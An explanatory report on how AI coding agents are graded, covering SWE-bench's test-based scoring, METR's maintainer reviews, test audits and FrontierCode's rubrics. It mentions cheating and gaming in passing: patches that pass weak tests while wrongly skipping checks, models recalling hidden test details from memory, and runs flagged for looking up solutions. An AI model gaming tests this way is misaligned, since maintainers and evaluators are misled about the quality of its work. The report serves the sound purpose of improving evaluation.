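# Measuring engineering judgment in AI coding agents beyond passing tests

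## What engineering judgment is, and what a test score leaves out

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading a codebase, editing files and running commands. Someone describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent searches the code, makes a change, runs the program, reads any error messages and tries again, often for dozens of steps. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the loop, supplies the tools and enforces permissions.

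Agents work within conventions that programmers set up for one another. A repository holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. Bug reports and feature requests arrive as issues. A patch is a set of edits to the code. Submitting a patch for review creates a pull request, which a maintainer, someone with authority over the project, either merges or refuses. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) gives an example in which GitHub Copilot received an issue, wrote a patch and opened a pull request with a description. A human reviewer commented, and Copilot replied with a further edit.

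A test suite is code that runs the project's other code and checks the results. People usually grade coding agents with tests because tests are easy to run and give the same result no matter who runs them. But tests only check whether a change works. Engineering judgment is choosing well among changes that all work, by weighing drawbacks and risks that appear later or affect other people.

### How a benchmark scores a patch

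The usual method comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. It kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. It then ran the tests before and after each human fix and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing, leaving 2,294 tasks. The merged human change is called the golden patch. The agent gets the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the tests that decide its score.

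To grade the agent's patch, a program does the following:

1. It resets the repository to its state just before the human fix.
2. It switches to an environment with the packages for that release and runs the project's install command.
3. It adds the hidden tests.
4. It applies the agent's patch.
5. It runs the tests and compares the results with two lists.

One list, FAIL_TO_PASS, holds the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, which check for the repair. The other, PASS_TO_PASS, holds the tests that passed both before and after, which check that nothing else broke. A patch resolves the task only if it passes every test on both lists, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks the agent resolves. The average task has a 195-word issue, a codebase of 438,000 lines and a human fix of about 33 lines. It has about 120 tests, of which about nine check for the repair.

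### Three patches for one bug

ISO-8601, the international standard for writing dates and times as text, allows several formats for the same date. For example, 2026-12-05, 2026-W49-6 and 2026-339 all refer to the same Saturday. Suppose a Python project crashes on timestamps that end in Z, which marks universal time in the standard. The hidden tests run the code on several such timestamps and check the output.

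*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark called DepDec-Bench and illustrates it with a task of this kind. An agent can fix the bug in at least three ways. It can add a new package that parses dates, write a parser by hand, or call a parsing function in dateutil, a date library the project already has.

These differ mostly in their dependencies. A dependency is third-party code that a project relies on and lists in a manifest file (requirements.txt in many Python projects, package.json in JavaScript). Dependencies usually have dependencies of their own, so one new line in the manifest can bring in several packages that nobody on the project chose.

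Each package also keeps changing. Many publishers number their releases by semantic versioning, in the form major.minor.patch. If the current version is 1.2.3, then 1.2.4 is a patch release and should only fix bugs ("patch" here does not mean a set of edits). Version 1.3.0 adds features and should not break existing uses, but version 2.0.0 may. If the publisher fixes a security hole only in 2.0.0, a project on version 1 may have to rewrite code to get the fix.

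| Patch | What it adds | Who pays later |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse dateutil | One call to a library already in the manifest | Almost nobody new. Maintainers already follow dateutil's releases, though dropping the library would now take a little more work. |
| Add a package | One call and one line in the manifest | Maintainers, who have another supplier's releases and security notices to follow; everyone who installs the project, since they now run the supplier's code too. |
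| Write a parser | A few dozen lines of the project's own code | The next programmer to touch date handling, who has to understand those lines first; users whose dates take a form that the author forgot. |

The hand-written parser mainly affects maintainability, which is how easily and safely people can understand, change and extend code later. If the agent wrote it as the quickest way to pass the tests, it is also technical debt, meaning work that a shortcut postpones and that tends to grow as other code comes to rely on the shortcut.

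Whether all three patches pass depends on when the grader installs dependencies. The SWE-bench procedure runs the install command before applying the agent's patch, so a package that only the patch declares would be missing when the tests run, and the patch would fail. It would fail even if the package was a good choice, and the same patch would pass if the package were already installed. The harness that Singla and colleagues plan applies the patch before installing dependencies, so all three patches would get full marks.

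### Why the score cannot rank them

Let T(p) = 1 if patch p passes every test on both lists, and T(p) = 0 otherwise. Let A be the set of patches with T(p) = 1. T cannot rank the patches in A because they all have the same score. Let C(p) be the total work, risk and delay expected to follow from merging p, added up over everyone who bears them. C can vary arbitrarily widely within A. The three date patches all have T = 1, but the table shows a different C for each.

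Averaging T over many tasks to get a benchmark score does not reveal differences in judgment. An agent that always reuses existing code and an agent that always writes its own parser can both score 80%.

Test scores may still be informative about judgment, since models that pass more tests might also choose better among passing patches. Finding out whether they do requires some measure of C. Some early evidence comes from Senior SWE-Bench, a Snorkel AI benchmark that reports both a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" one, which also counts design preferences and a taste judge's score. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports the July 2026 results. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 had nearly equal basic rates, at 39.8% and 39.5%, but their tasteful rates were 25.0% and 17.4%. GPT-5.5 had a higher basic rate than Fable 5 (56.8% to 46.5%) but a lower tasteful rate (15.9%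 to 29.1%). These results cover only a handful of models on one benchmark, and a taste judge can be wrong too.

Adding more tests helps up to a point. A short script can fail any patch that adds an entry to the manifest, which would separate the new-package patch from the other two. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, built 100 tasks along these lines. Practising engineers wrote the change requests, and each task has its own weighted criteria, most of them executable. Some criteria are blockers, which a patch has to satisfy whatever else it gets right, because a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. Each such check helps distinguish between patches that would otherwise all pass. But someone first has to decide that adding a package is bad for this project, and that decision is not in the code.

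### Whose costs, and how much they count

C involves an implicit choice of weights. We can split it into parts, such as exposure to security holes, complexity, reliance on outside suppliers and time to delivery, and write C(p) = w₁c₁(p) + w₂c₂(p) + w₃c₃(p) + w₄c₄(p). If one patch is no worse than another on every part, the weights don't matter and every project should agree on the ranking. The reuse patch comes close to meeting this condition because it is short, brings in no new supplier and took no longer to write.

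If the project did not already include dateutil, engineers would no longer agree on which patch is better. A payments company that has to vet every supplier may prefer fifty lines of its own code. A two-person startup that wants to ship today will take the package, and a library with thousands of users may refuse it because each of those users would have to install it too. All of them can be competent and agree on every fact about the two patches, but still assign different values to w.

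Some cases are easier to judge. Singla and colleagues would score home-made cryptography as unsafe, and few engineers would disagree. They identify two obstacles to evaluating the rest. Projects seldom record which alternatives they considered, which makes realistic tasks hard to build, and a dependency choice rarely has a single correct answer, which makes it hard to score. Any instrument that ranks passing patches reflects someone's view of how much each quality matters, even if its makers don't state those weights.

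### When the tests get their own job wrong

Unlike the error-free tests assumed so far, real tests sometimes reject valid patches (false negatives) and accept patches that are wrong or unacceptable (false positives).

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a false negative that also involves dates. An issue in Django, a Python web framework, reported that a date-selection widget crashed on very large years. The hidden test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0" for such input, a string that does not appear in the issue. An agent could reasonably follow the project's convention and return the submitted values, as the widget already does for other invalid dates, but that patch would fail. Some false negatives therefore penalize the judgment that one would want to measure.

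These problems are common even in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers screened for them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 Verified tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. Those were the tasks most likely to be broken, so the figure does not apply to the whole set. To examine the whole set, Aggarwal and Hu had two language models compare each task's description with its tests. The models flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. On tasks with known answers, the method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

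The researchers then had a model loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed. Some of them may be bad patches that the looser tests let through. When the researchers forced the same loosening on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

Better tests can catch only one of the two kinds of false positive. If the hand-written parser handles Z correctly but accepts 30 February, another test would catch the error. According to Aggarwal and Hu, one project that wrote stronger tests for Verified rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions. But more date tests would not reveal that a maintainer would refuse a correct parser because dateutil was already available. Measuring how often maintainers refuse patches that pass requires asking maintainers, and the evaluation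 group METR has asked some.

### Where the scores stand in late 2026

The best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023 resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. In November 2026, the vendor Morph listed a score of 89.9% on SWE-bench Pro for Claude Opus 5.5, as reported by the model's maker. The best score in Scale AI's standard setup was 61.5%, for a different model, so the gap between the two scores reflects differences in both model and harness.

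OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because every frontier model it tested could reproduce golden patches or task details from memory. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were broken. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) complains that OpenAI did not publish task-by-task labels from its audit of either benchmark, so outsiders cannot recompute a clean score.

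The best agents still fail many tasks on newer benchmarks. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at 74.1% on DeepSWE 1.1, whose tasks call for longer solutions, and at 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4. On the tasks that Pigott selected for their difficulty, Opus 5.5 reached 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. On the older sets, though, the best agents now pass most of the tasks that a correct patch can pass. Differences between agents increasingly lie within A, where T cannot detect them.

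### AIDev, a record of agents at work

Benchmarks set artificial tasks, even when the bugs are real. Many studies of what agents do in live projects use AIDev, a public dataset from Li and colleagues. It holds 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in 116,211 repositories, up to August 1, 2025. Most analyses use a subset called AIDev-pop, which has 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks). The subset includes review comments and line-by-line edits. It usually comes with 6,618 human pull requests for comparison, which *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) dates to the first half of 2025.

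Studies that cite "AIDev-pop" may rest on quite different samples, because the name has had two meanings. In the first release, which *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes, AIDev-pop included only repositories with at least 500 stars and had about 7,100 pull requests.

Several features of the AIDev dataset affect every result built on it. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) counted 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests as Codex's and only 459 as Claude Code's, so pooled figures for "agents" mostly describe Codex in its first months. AIDev identifies an agent's work by bot accounts, labels and traces in the edit history, so it misses code that a developer produced with an agent and submitted under their own name without such traces. The human pull requests are a loose baseline because, as Singla and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows whether people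 and agents had similar tasks. The models are also more than a year old. Researchers still use the dataset. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (October 2026) took its sample from AIDev and limited its findings to agent-written pull requests in fairly popular open-source projects, which excludes private and legacy code.

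## What maintainers reject in patches that pass the tests

METR has twice compared test results with human reviews of the code. In the first comparison, a small study called *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. It passed the hidden tests 38% of the time (plus or minus 19 points). METR's staff then read 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged without further work.

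Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, two had other quality problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one mergeable. The projects' maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours per issue writing the original fixes. The 11 patches that failed the tests had missing tests, poor documentation and bad formatting at similar rates, so the patches that passed were not noticeably better in these respects. But four patches are too few to establish much, and the reviewers did not maintain these projects and were not blinded.

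### Four maintainers and 296 patches

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published by METR in March 2026, fixed both problems. METR recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects: two from scikit-learn (machine learning), one from Sphinx (documentation) and one from pytest (testing). They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues. The research organization Epoch AI had already generated the patches by running five models in the same harness.

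METR removed leftover debugging files and uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood before the fix. Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub and either accepted them or requested changes. They also gave their main reason for requesting any changes and estimated each patch's progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

METR counted every patch that failed the automated grader as a rejection, so a model's maintainer score is the share of all its patches that passed the tests and a maintainer would merge. The counts for each model show that maintainers reviewed 265 passing patches. The other 31 patches they reviewed appear to be failing ones, included to check this counting rule. These covered 27 issues, and the grader had failed a valid patch on only one of them. METR did not pick these patches at random, and with only 27 issues, the true rate of such errors could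 be several times higher.

The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. Blinding matters because some maintainers reject code because it seems machine-made. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Vanderose (2026) found that maintainers' stated reasons ranged from build failures to "looks AI to me". METR's blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might remember an old human fix or recognize a model's style. Either would tend to make the agents look worse by comparison.

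Maintainers reviewed the patches without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that a project runs on every submission, because it would not work on such old versions of the code. Without these checks, a maintainer could miss a breakage, or could refuse a patch over formatting that a tool would normally have caught before review. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a test-based grader and asked them to ignore missing tests. That instruction favored the agents, because all four passing patches in the 2025 study had failed on that point.

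### Golden patches as a noise check

The maintainers also reviewed 47 golden patches, a random half of the human fixes. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. They mostly objected to details. On average, they rated the golden patches 90% of the way to mergeable, and about 85% of the patches scored 80% or higher.

Reviewers outside METR's study have disagreed on a similar scale. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an older experiment in which 35 professional developers judged whether patches were correct, with five developers judging each patch. All five agreed on 118 of 189 patches (62%), even though they were judging only correctness, not style.

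METR therefore divides each model's maintainer score by 0.68. A model whose patches maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. The grader's scores need no adjustment because every golden patch passes the tests.

METR's division by 0.68 makes sense under a simple model of reviewing. Suppose that a share q of an agent's patches are as good as golden patches, and that maintainers accept 68% of those and none of the rest. The raw score is then 0.68q, and dividing by 0.68 recovers q. If maintainers also accept a share f of the worse patches, the raw score becomes 0.68q + f(1 − q). With f = 10%, a raw score of 34% corresponds to a q of about 41%, but METR's adjustment would give 50%.

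The 68% baseline is also uncertain. With 47 patches, its standard error is about 7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. A raw score of 34% would then translate into anything from 62% down to 42%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

### The size of the gap

The adjusted maintainer score averaged 24.2 points (standard error 2.7) below the grader's score across the five models. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

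These two gaps determine the underlying averages. If G is the average grader score and M is the average raw maintainer score, then G − M = 34.9 and G − M/0.68 = 24.2, which gives an M of about 23% and a G of about 58%. Maintainers would therefore have merged about 39% of the patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the golden patches. Dividing 39% by 68% to allow for noise gives 58%, so about 42% of passing patches would not be merged, which METR's summary rounds up to "roughly half".

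The gap remained when METR counted a patch as a success if it passed the tests and the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The adjusted scores were still about half the grader's, so fussiness about final details does not explain the gap. The gap appeared in every project, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's large gap may partly reflect one person's standards.

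The grader and the maintainers judged the same first attempts, so the gap between their verdicts is a fair measure of how much a benchmark score overstates what a maintainer would merge unchanged. Comparisons between agents and people are less fair, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR acknowledges this and does not claim that agents can't write mergeable patches. It expects better prompting to fix many of the faults.

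### A trend too fragile to use

The adjusted maintainer scores also rose more slowly than the grader's, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). If this difference were confirmed, benchmarks would be overstating progress as well as ability. However, the difference is significant only at the 10% level and depends heavily on which models are in the sample.

When METR kept only the models that were state of the art at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference in trend shrank, with the grader's scores rising 4.1 points a year faster than the maintainers' (standard error 12.1). The gap between the scores fell only from 24.2 points to 20.6. On scikit-learn alone, maintainer scores instead rose 12.1 points a year faster than the grader's (standard error 10.0).

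In a LessWrong discussion, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, one participant objected that METR had mixed flagship models with mid-range ones and had stopped at Claude Sonnet 4.5, just before a jump in quality with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The trend line is based on only five models, so either choice could change its slope. METR calls the evidence on the trend weak.

### Why they refused

METR sorted rejections by the maintainer's main reason. "Core functionality" means the patch does not fix the issue or has bugs, and "breaks other code" means it damages something else in the project. "Code quality" covers faults such as verbose code or not following the project's standards.

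The mix of reasons for rejection shifted from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had core functionality problems. From 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly rose. Many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them but were rejected for code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality.

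GPT-5 is the clearest example of how agents with similar test scores can differ. It passed the tests about as often as Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker. The difference also appears in METR's estimates of time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the grader | Time horizon by grader | Time horizon by maintainers |
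|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

The time-horizon estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length and METR had to extrapolate. GPT-5 was the only OpenAI model in the study, and the shared harness may have suited it less well.

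METR's headline figure combines both kinds of false positive, wrong code that better tests could have caught and working code that maintainers don't want. The maintainers' reasons separate the two only roughly, because each rejection has a single main reason and the maintainers read the code without running the project's checks. Audits of the tests give a second estimate of how much wrong code passes them.

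### Wrong code that passes

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human pull request changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of each project's test files on 877 patches by three agents. All of the patches had passed on SWE-bench Verified, but 7.8% failed when all the test files were run.

The researchers then used a language model to look for tests on which an agent's patch and the golden patch gave different results, and it found such tests for 29.6% of the patches. One case involved a bug in SymPy, a Python algebra library. Creating an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The golden patch corrected the check. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the false error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates.

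A patch can differ from the golden patch and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the divergent patches. Wu and colleagues report that Wang's team judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide on the other 51. Extrapolating from these results, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of passing patches are incorrect.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, got a higher figure by strengthening the tests. They had a model write tests to cover code around the fix that the existing tests never ran. The model then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and more tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, which is the 20% that Aggarwal and Hu cite. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. In a sample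 of 100 rejected patches, the researchers attributed 47 failures to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

Some of the rejected patches may have been valid, because the model saw the golden patch while writing the tests. Yu and colleagues found that the new tests required some peculiarity of the golden patch in 53 of the 500 tasks, and they rewrote or removed those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15%. Yu and colleagues describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this figure is a share of tasks and does not measure how many valid patches the new tests rejected.

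In one Django task, 25 patches failed a new test because they could not handle a database password stored as a number instead of text. The golden patch handles numeric passwords, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue does not mention them. Some maintainers would call the failure a bug, and others would say that nobody stores a password as a number.

Going by these figures, weak tests probably explain part of METR's gap but not all of it. Suppose 20% of METR's passing patches were wrong and the maintainers refused all of them. Of every 100 passing patches, maintainers would then have merged 39 of the 80 correct ones, or 49%. If only 8% were wrong, the rate would be 42%. Both rates are well below the 68% for golden patches. This is only a rough estimate, because the audits covered different agents and more projects than METR did.

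### Good code that fails

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 mostly because its tests could reject correct patches. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, the tests required particular implementation details, and in another 18.8% they checked for features that the task description left out.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, illustrates the first problem. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that the human author invented and that does not appear in the issue. A correct patch that uses any other name fails at the import, before the tests check what it does. A SymPy task illustrates the second problem. The human pull request fixed three issues and its tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one.

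Memorization makes such tasks misleading for comparing models, because a higher score can simply mean better recall. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from around the release of Django 4.1.

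OpenAI's findings also matter for METR's results, because METR counts any patch that fails the grader as a rejection. If the grader fails many good patches, maintainer scores should be higher and the true gap smaller. METR found this problem in one issue out of 27, which suggests a small effect, and its results stayed about the same after it corrected for it. But OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that its model often failed, so the two figures are hard to compare. Maintainers also reject plenty of correct code, so the fact that they reject a failing patch does not prove that the tests were right.

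SWE-bench Pro has both faults. OpenAI's July 2026 audit screened the 731 public tasks automatically and sent 286 for closer review. Researchers assisted by AI agents judged 200 of those broken, and a separate panel of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were a fairly small part of the problem. The agent-assisted review found such tests in 4.1% of all tasks, and they were the engineers' most common complaint in 9.4%.

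Other audits of Pro also found both kinds of error. Datacurve had a language model judge patches on 30 randomly chosen tasks and found that Pro's tests accepted wrong code 8.5% of the time and rejected correct code 24% of the time, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong commenter who audited the whole set judged 15–24% of the tasks either too ambiguous to solve or too narrowly tested.

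When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 Pro tasks, slightly more than the 14.6-point drop on Verified. This suggests there are more weak tests than OpenAI found. OpenAI's screening relied partly on records of failed attempts, which don't include incorrect patches that pass weak tests.

### Whether newer models do better

The newest model in METR's study dates from September 2025. As of November 16, 2026, METR's *Notes* page, where it published the study, listed no repeat with later models. Maintainers would probably accept more of current agents' patches, since code quality was already improving between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but nobody has used the same method to measure how many more.

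In 2026, models could still pass tests without writing code that people wanted. In the Senior SWE-Bench results that Ehrenberg reported, GPT-5.5 was strong on tests but weak on taste, much like GPT-5 in METR's study. FrontierCode, which Cognition released in June 2026, is the closest thing to a repeat of METR's study with maintainers. According to *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks*, by the newsletter writer pakodas, more than 20 maintainers helped build it. It grades newer models against criteria written in advance, so no maintainer has to read each patch.

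## Grading patches against maintainers' written criteria

METR's method needs a maintainer to read every patch, so each new model requires another round of expert reviews. For each FrontierCode task, a maintainer instead writes down in advance what a solution must do to be worth merging, and software then applies those criteria to any number of patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 such tasks, which the company Cognition built with maintainers of 36 open-source repositories. Each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours.

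The agent receives a task description about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, along with the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. A human newcomer to the project would get much the same information.

### What the grader checks

Lu and colleagues divide mergeability into six parts and match each one to a method of checking it.

| Part | What a good patch does | How the grader checks it |
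|---|---|---|
| Behavioral correctness | Solves the problem | Adds hidden tests and runs them. On open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to the patch. |
| Regression safety | Breaks nothing that worked before | Runs a command that has to finish without an error |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Builds and follows the project's formatting rules | Runs a command, as above |
| Test correctness | Includes tests that capture the desired behavior | Runs the agent's tests on the unfixed code, where they have to fail |
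| Scope | Touches only what it needs to | Compares the patch with limits on files and size |
| Code quality | Follows conventions, has a sound design and reads clearly | Has an LLM judge score the patch against a written prompt |

The agent's tests should also be run on the unfixed code, where any test that passes cannot be detecting the bug. But a test can also fail there for a reason unrelated to the bug, such as calling a function that only the patch introduces, so a failure is only weak evidence that the test detects the bug.

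*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan et al., 2026), a benchmark suite from Scale AI, uses a related check for tasks in which the agent writes tests for code that already works. The agent's tests are run on the working code, then again after the relevant functions are replaced with empty stubs. They should pass the first time and fail the second. In one task, the stub returned 0 instead of processing a mailbox. GPT-5.4 had tested a mailbox whose messages had all been read already, for which 0 is also the right answer, so its tests passed on the stubbed code.

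The scope check can specify which files the agent may edit, must leave alone or must delete. It can also limit how many lines or files change, and a language model can check that an edit stays within a single function, for example.

Adapted tests address the pylint problem, in which hidden tests import a function name that the agent cannot know. Cognition's tool, mutagent, uses a language model to edit the tests so that names and error messages match the agent's patch, and then the tests run as usual. The tool can also edit the application code, so it might hide a real fault in the patch while correcting a harmless mismatch.

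Before Cognition accepts a task, the task's author writes a lazy or wrong solution and tries to get it past the grading, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that it passes. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, also looks for ways to cheat. The author also has to write four solutions of varying quality to confirm that their scores spread out between 0 and 100%.

### How the criteria become a score

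Each criterion is either a blocker or a non-blocker. Let rᵢ(p) = 1 if patch p meets criterion i and 0 if it does not, and let wᵢ be the weight that the maintainer gave that criterion. The score is then

S(p) = 0 if p fails any blocker, and otherwise S(p) = Σ wᵢrᵢ(p) / Σ wᵢ.

Lu and colleagues also report a pass rate, which is the share of patches that clear every blocker.

Here is an invented rubric for the date bug, with weights that add up to 10. In this version, the patch that reuses dateutil is correct but has cryptic variable names.

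| Criterion | Blocker? | Weight | Reuse dateutil | Add a package | Write a parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamps ending in Z parse correctly | Yes | 3 | Met | Met | Met |
| The project builds and its older tests pass | Yes | 2 | Met | Met | Met |
| The new tests fail on the unfixed code | Yes | 1 | Met | Met | Met |
| The manifest is unchanged | Yes | 1 | Met | Failed | Met |
| The code uses the project's existing date library | No | 2 | Met | Failed | Failed |
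| The code is easy to read | No | 1 | Failed | Met | Met |
| **Score** | | | **90%** | **0%** | **80%** |

The package patch meets criteria worth 7 of the 10 points but scores zero because it changes the manifest, which violates a blocking criterion. If the maintainer had not made that criterion a blocker, the patch would have scored 70%. If the maintainer had instead made reuse a blocker, the hand-written parser would have dropped from 80% to zero. Choosing which criteria are blockers therefore tends to matter more than setting the weights.

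Each model gets five runs per task. An agent that reuses dateutil in three runs and adds a package in the other two would average 54%.

### Two patches that print the same warnings

One FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that printed warnings from many places in its code. The maintainer wanted a single helper, LOG_WARNING(), to handle them all by adding the prefix "warning:" and always printing to standard error, the output channel programs use for errors and warnings.

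For warnings that span several lines, the maintainer's version calls LOG_WARNING() once and chains all the lines to that call. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called LOG_WARNING() for the first line and sent the rest directly to std::cerr, the C++ name for standard error.

The two versions print exactly the same text, so no test of the output can distinguish them. But if someone later changed LOG_WARNING() to write to a log file, the maintainer's warnings would go entirely to the file, while only the first line of each of Opus's would go there and the rest would still print on the screen. Someone would then have to find and fix each split warning, and avoiding that work is a good reason to have a helper.

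The maintainer made this criterion a blocker, so Opus's patch scores zero. Another maintainer might have merged it with a comment, or fixed the lines by hand in a minute. But using the helper may not be a matter of taste, since the task description asked for it wherever the code printed a warning.

### Scores on the three versions

Cognition has released three versions, and their scores are not interchangeable.

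In the first, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, followed by GPT-5.5 with 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.7%. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 51.8% on all 150. Each set contains the smaller ones, so these scores imply averages of about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. The 13.4% is therefore low largely because Cognition selected hard tasks. Kimi K2.6, the best open model at the time, scored 3.8%, 16% and 37% on the three sets, implying 79% on the easiest 50.

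Lu and colleagues tested each model at every available level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, and reported its results at the level with the best average. This hides cases where a model got worse when it reasoned longer, and it slightly favors models with more levels.

Version 1.1 kept the sets of 100 and 150 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, any run flagged for looking up solutions on the internet scores zero. Models also run in different harnesses, such as Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so each score reflects both the model and its harness.

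Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws its tasks from 55% more repositories than version 1.1 and has 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines.

| Model | Version 1.1, hardest 100 tasks | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
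| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Every model scored lower on version 2.0 because it is a harder test. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from about 11 points on version 1.1 to 28 on version 2.0. Version 1.1 has only 100 tasks, so the standard error of a score near 50% could be as large as 5 points. Most of the differences between models on that version are too small to rank them confidently.

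### Requirements that nobody states

Cognition says version 2.0 can test agents on incomplete prompts largely because of what it calls thoroughness criteria. These cover requirements for a correct solution that the prompt doesn't state but an agent should be able to infer from the prompt and the existing code. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and a sibling part has the same bug, the agent has to find and fix both.

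Being thorough can conflict with staying in scope. A maintainer may welcome a fix for a sibling bug but refuse a cleanup of a neighboring function, even though neither was requested. The agent has to guess which unrequested changes the maintainer would want.

OpenAI counted hidden requirements as a defect when it audited SWE-bench Verified. A thoroughness criterion is fair only if a competent engineer could have inferred it. Cognition relies on its authors and reviewers to decide whether that is the case, and outsiders cannot easily check their decisions because it keeps the FrontierCode tasks private.

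*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) covers requirements that an agent has to learn from other people because it cannot infer them from code. Each of its 101 assignments is set in a simulated software organization with 26 colleagues who have their own responsibilities and limited knowledge. The agent starts with a brief handoff note and has to question colleagues, resolve contradictions and implement the change. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the note averages just over 200 words and the requirements are spread over six colleagues on average.

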